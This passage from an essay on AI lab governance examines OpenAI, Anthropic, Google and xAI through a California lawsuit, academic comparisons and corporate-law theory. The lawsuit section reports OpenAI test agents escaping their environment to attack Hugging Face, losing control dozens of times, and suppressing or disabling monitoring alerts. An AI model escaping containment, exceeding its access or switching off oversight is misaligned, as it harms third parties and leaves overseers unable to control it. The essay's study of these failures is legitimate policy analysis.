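Google's reversal suggests that a lab's structure might affect how long a refusal lasts more than whether the lab refuses at all. Staff protests fade and founders change their minds, but a trust with a board majority could in principle hold a company to its earlier position. Google's promise lasted almost seven years. Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether its structure will make the refusal last longer.

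### OpenAI's agents and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled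 on the allegations.

OpenAI's mission and its financial interests plausibly conflicted here, because better isolation and closer monitoring take time and computing power. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures across OpenAI, so it could have intervened, but it may not have known enough to do so. If the company missed the warning signs, a committee that relied on the company's reports would have missed them too.

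Automated monitoring can also fail. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had also reorganised its safety staff several times. The critical *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams that the company dissolved over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the attack. Members of a dissolved team may continue their work elsewhere, but an overseer may not know whom to ask.

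Ordinary companies have had similar trouble. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed attacks by their own models. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the testing organisation METR has told Congress that many leading labs rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. OpenAI objects that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

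These disclosures suggest that the problem has more to do with the technology and the race to develop it than with any one company's structure. They don't show that every lab was equally careless, because the incidents may differ greatly in severity and a lab that looks harder will find more of them.

### What the 2025 memorandum added

When OpenAI's recapitalisation closed in October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". A year later, the legal claims in his lawsuit were not based on those concessions.

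The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim depends on OpenAI having a charity at the top, a PBC's duties or an agreement with the state, so Bonta could have brought both against Google.

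Critics had urged him to use the memorandum. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). One likely reason he took another route is that a claim under the memorandum would require proving that OpenAI had broken a particular promise, such as giving the safety committee enough staff. Under general law, the state can challenge the conduct directly and seek penalties.

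Those penalties could be tiny or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against both the company and the Foundation, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every four minutes at annualised revenue of $50 billion. If a court instead counted misleading statements separately for each customer who saw them, there could be millions of violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes to how it operates, which may matter more than the fines.

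Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation together with the company it supervises, and the complaint refers to them jointly as "OpenAI". This is awkward for a body that is supposed to act as an independent check. It doesn't prove that the Foundation neglected its role, because lawyers usually name every organisation that might be liable.

The memorandum gives the attorney general regular meetings with OpenAI's senior staff, yet the state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. It could also show what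 the Foundation's committee knew, unless the parties settle first.

One requirement in the memorandum did produce a visible result. OpenAI had a year to add a director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the company was responding to the uproar over its agents, though the uproar and the deadline may both have played a part. Still, it is much easier to check whether OpenAI has filled a seat by a certain date than whether it has prioritised safety.

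A reviewer should also ask about the enforcer's incentives. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might worry more about driving such companies away.

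### Lévesque's comparison of three labs

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a report for the AI Now Institute, published on 19 November 2026. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but only Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Lévesque examined the companies' structures alongside what they did, to see whether legal form affected their conduct.

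Lévesque concludes that the structure had little effect on the companies, which "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favour of financial interests. The main reason is the cost of AI. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, even with $33.2 billion in revenue. A company in that position has to keep raising money, whatever its charter requires. Lévesque expects stock market listings to further weaken the incentive to put the mission first.

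Comparing labs with different structures is a sensible way to study the problem. If three quite different structures lead to much the same conduct, structure is unlikely to be the main cause. OpenAI has also operated under several structures, so researchers can compare its conduct under each.

But three companies are a very small sample. Anthropic differs from Google in its founders, age, size and customers as well as its structure, and any of these could explain a difference in conduct. OpenAI's structure changed while its need for money was growing from billions to hundreds of billions of dollars, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed its behaviour.

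Lévesque's claim that the labs settle *any* conflict in favour of money also seems too strong, because Anthropic refused the military contract. One could reply that the refusal helped Anthropic commercially, since many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed. But if every sacrifice that customers approve of counts as marketing, hardly any decision could count against the claim. It would be fairer to judge a decision by what the directors expected when they made it, though outsiders rarely find that out.

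### What the AI Safety Index records

The Future of Life Institute regularly publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on broad areas of their safety work. The panel considers company structure as part of this. The winter 2025 edition describes the structure of eight companies but doesn't score it separately. Anthropic and OpenAI each get several paragraphs. For Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, there is little more than a note that they are for-profit companies.

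These descriptions help track changes from one edition to the next. For example, according to the index, xAI dropped its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2024 but kept describing itself as one in court for at least a year afterward. A reviewer who relied on the company's own description would have got its legal form wrong. Checking the charter would have prevented the mistake, and the missing annual reports, which Nevada requires from benefit corporations, might have raised a doubt.

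The index is much less useful for testing whether structures work. If reviewers give a company a better grade partly because it has a trust, then finding that companies with trusts get better grades doesn't show that trusts improve conduct. A better test would compare structure with measures of conduct alone, such as whether a lab publishes its test results before release. Even then, eight companies in two countries would support only a tentative conclusion.

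### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales theorize that companies will lose their social commitments even if most of their shareholders care about those commitments. They call this "amoral drift", and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the theory to AI labs.

Suppose a lab has a billion shares worth $100 each, and a bidder who plans to drop its safety testing offers $110. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would gain $10,000 by selling. She might gladly give up that much to prevent a serious accident, but she owns only a millionth of the company, so her choice will almost certainly not affect the outcome. She sells, and so do others who reason the same way. Directors who expect such a bid may cut the testing themselves to raise the share price and deter it.

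Hart and Zingales suggest remedies such as social commitments in the charter, shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. All of these take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used versions of them.

The Harvard chapter argues that the labs guarded against the wrong people. AI companies depend on what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", the scarce researchers and the large technology companies that supply computing power, and they pay many of them partly in equity. An engineer with $5 million in shares who expects a delayed launch to lower the share price by 10% stands to lose $500,000. The engineer can't vote the directors out but can quit, and so can a hundred colleagues with similar holdings. OpenAI's staff threatened to quit together in November 2023.

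This theory explains that crisis better than one about greedy shareholders does. But staff may not always push towards profit. Employees forced Google out of Project Maven. *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, by Sharma and Monalisa, recounts how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Some of Anthropic's current researchers publicly agreed with parts of that warning.

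The chapter also raises the question of who supervises the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the trustees can be sued by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. But shareholders have much more reason to sue trustees who hurt the company's profits than trustees who allow it to do something profitable and dangerous.

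### Weiss on informal power

Weiss reaches a similar conclusion by asking who can make a startup fail. Investors can refuse to put in more money, a cloud company can withhold computing power, and founders can take their knowledge elsewhere. An overseer who cares only about the public may still give in to them if the lab would otherwise collapse and leave the field to less careful companies.

A reviewer can list everyone who can appoint or remove a director, then list everyone who could halt the lab's work within a few months, such as a lender, a chip supplier or the 20 researchers who know how to train its next model. If no one is on both lists, the formal overseers may have to bargain for whatever they want.

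Weiss also separates conflicts of interest, where managers know about a danger and accept it for the money, from lack of competence, where they fail to notice it. Independent outsiders should help with conflicts of interest, but they usually know less about the product than the founders do, so they may be worse at noticing dangers. The state accuses OpenAI of both problems, alleging that it put growth first and missed the signs that its agents had escaped. More independent directors would not necessarily have fixed the monitoring.

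Rivalry between labs can also change what a sincere overseer wants. Trustees who believe a careless competitor will soon release a dangerous model may approve their own lab's launch, hoping to keep a safer company ahead. To outsiders, that decision would look the same as giving in to investors.

### The case that structures work out of sight

Defenders of these structures can argue that their main effects are invisible. Managers who expect a safety committee to reject a launch may run more tests before they propose it, or never propose it at all. So a committee that never blocks anything may be useless, or it may be effective enough to deter managers from proposing bad plans.

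An absence of visible interventions should lower a reviewer's opinion of an overseer only moderately. Suppose an effective overseer would publicly block or change something in 20% of years, and an ineffective one in 2%. Three years would pass without a public intervention 51% of the time with the effective overseer and 94% with the ineffective one. A reviewer who started out thinking the two were equally likely should now put the chance that the overseer is effective at about 35%. These figures are invented, but the true ones would have to be much further apart for a few years without intervention to establish that the overseer is ineffective.

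A public mission may also attract job applicants who worry about safety, and once hired, they may challenge risky plans long before any director hears of them. Investors who have read that a lab might sacrifice profit have less reason to object when it does.

Some critics who write from the investors' side think these powers are real. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) warns that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to sacrifice for the mission. It compares them to the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territories, and several US states sold their Unilever investments in response.

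Unilever then got around the board in 2022 by selling the Israeli business, with the right to use the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, to a local company that kept selling the ice cream. The board had enough power to cost investors money, but the owner could still defeat its decision by transferring intellectual property. OpenAI's and Anthropic's overseers are not known to have imposed a comparable cost on their investors.

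Companies owned by foundations provide more evidence, though not about AI. They are fairly common in Europe, where Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg are well-known examples, and the Harvard chapter reports that they have been relatively profitable. Some research suggests that they work better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers, and some suggests that they flourish when those directors feel like owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards provide little separation. Anthropic's trustees are separate, but according to the chapter, people with one-year terms probably won't feel much like owners. That concern is reasonable but not decisive, because the trustees can renew their terms without limit.

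Anyone with access to a lab's records could look for hidden effects directly in drafts of launch plans, requests for more computing power for safety tests, and proposals that managers withdrew before a vote. If managers changed plans because they expected an objection, some of them probably wrote that down. A lab that wants credit for such effects could let an outside reviewer read these documents in confidence and publish a summary. Without such a review, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the structure deters managers or has no effect.

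### Making some of the checks compulsory

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) study OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and conclude that lawmakers should not leave the design of governance structures to founders. They propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. They also ask whether startups that write public aims into their structures risk neglecting ordinary good governance.

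The proposal has a clear advantage over voluntary promises because a company could not drop the committee by amending its charter, which is how xAI dropped its benefit status. If several ordinary companies had to set up similar committees at the same time, researchers would also have a better comparison than they do now.

But OpenAI already had such a committee, attached to its Foundation, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A required committee would need its own technical staff, access to internal test results and authority over experiments as well as releases. Its members would also usually depend on whoever elects the board for their seats. A rule limited to startups would not cover Google and Meta, and a state's corporate law covers only companies incorporated there. Whitehead notes that Musk moved SpaceX to Texas, where the business court favors directors, and later merged xAI into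 it.

Federal securities law avoids that last problem because it applies to companies listed in the United States wherever they are incorporated. In *Coming Soon* (2026), the announcement of the AI Now report, Lévesque points to shareholder activism and the stricter accountability rules for listed companies as ways for the public to hold labs to their missions. Anthropic's founders can outvote other shareholders on general matters, so activists there would have to rely mostly on publicity and the company's duty not to mislead investors.

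That duty works best when promises are precise. If a lab told investors that an independent evaluator tests every model before release, and secretly stopped the testing, shareholders who lost money might have a case. Courts often treat a broad aim, such as benefiting humanity, as too vague to mislead anyone. Companies can therefore reduce their legal risk by promising less, so a reviewer should watch for changes in wording. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 left the word "safely" out of its mission statement.
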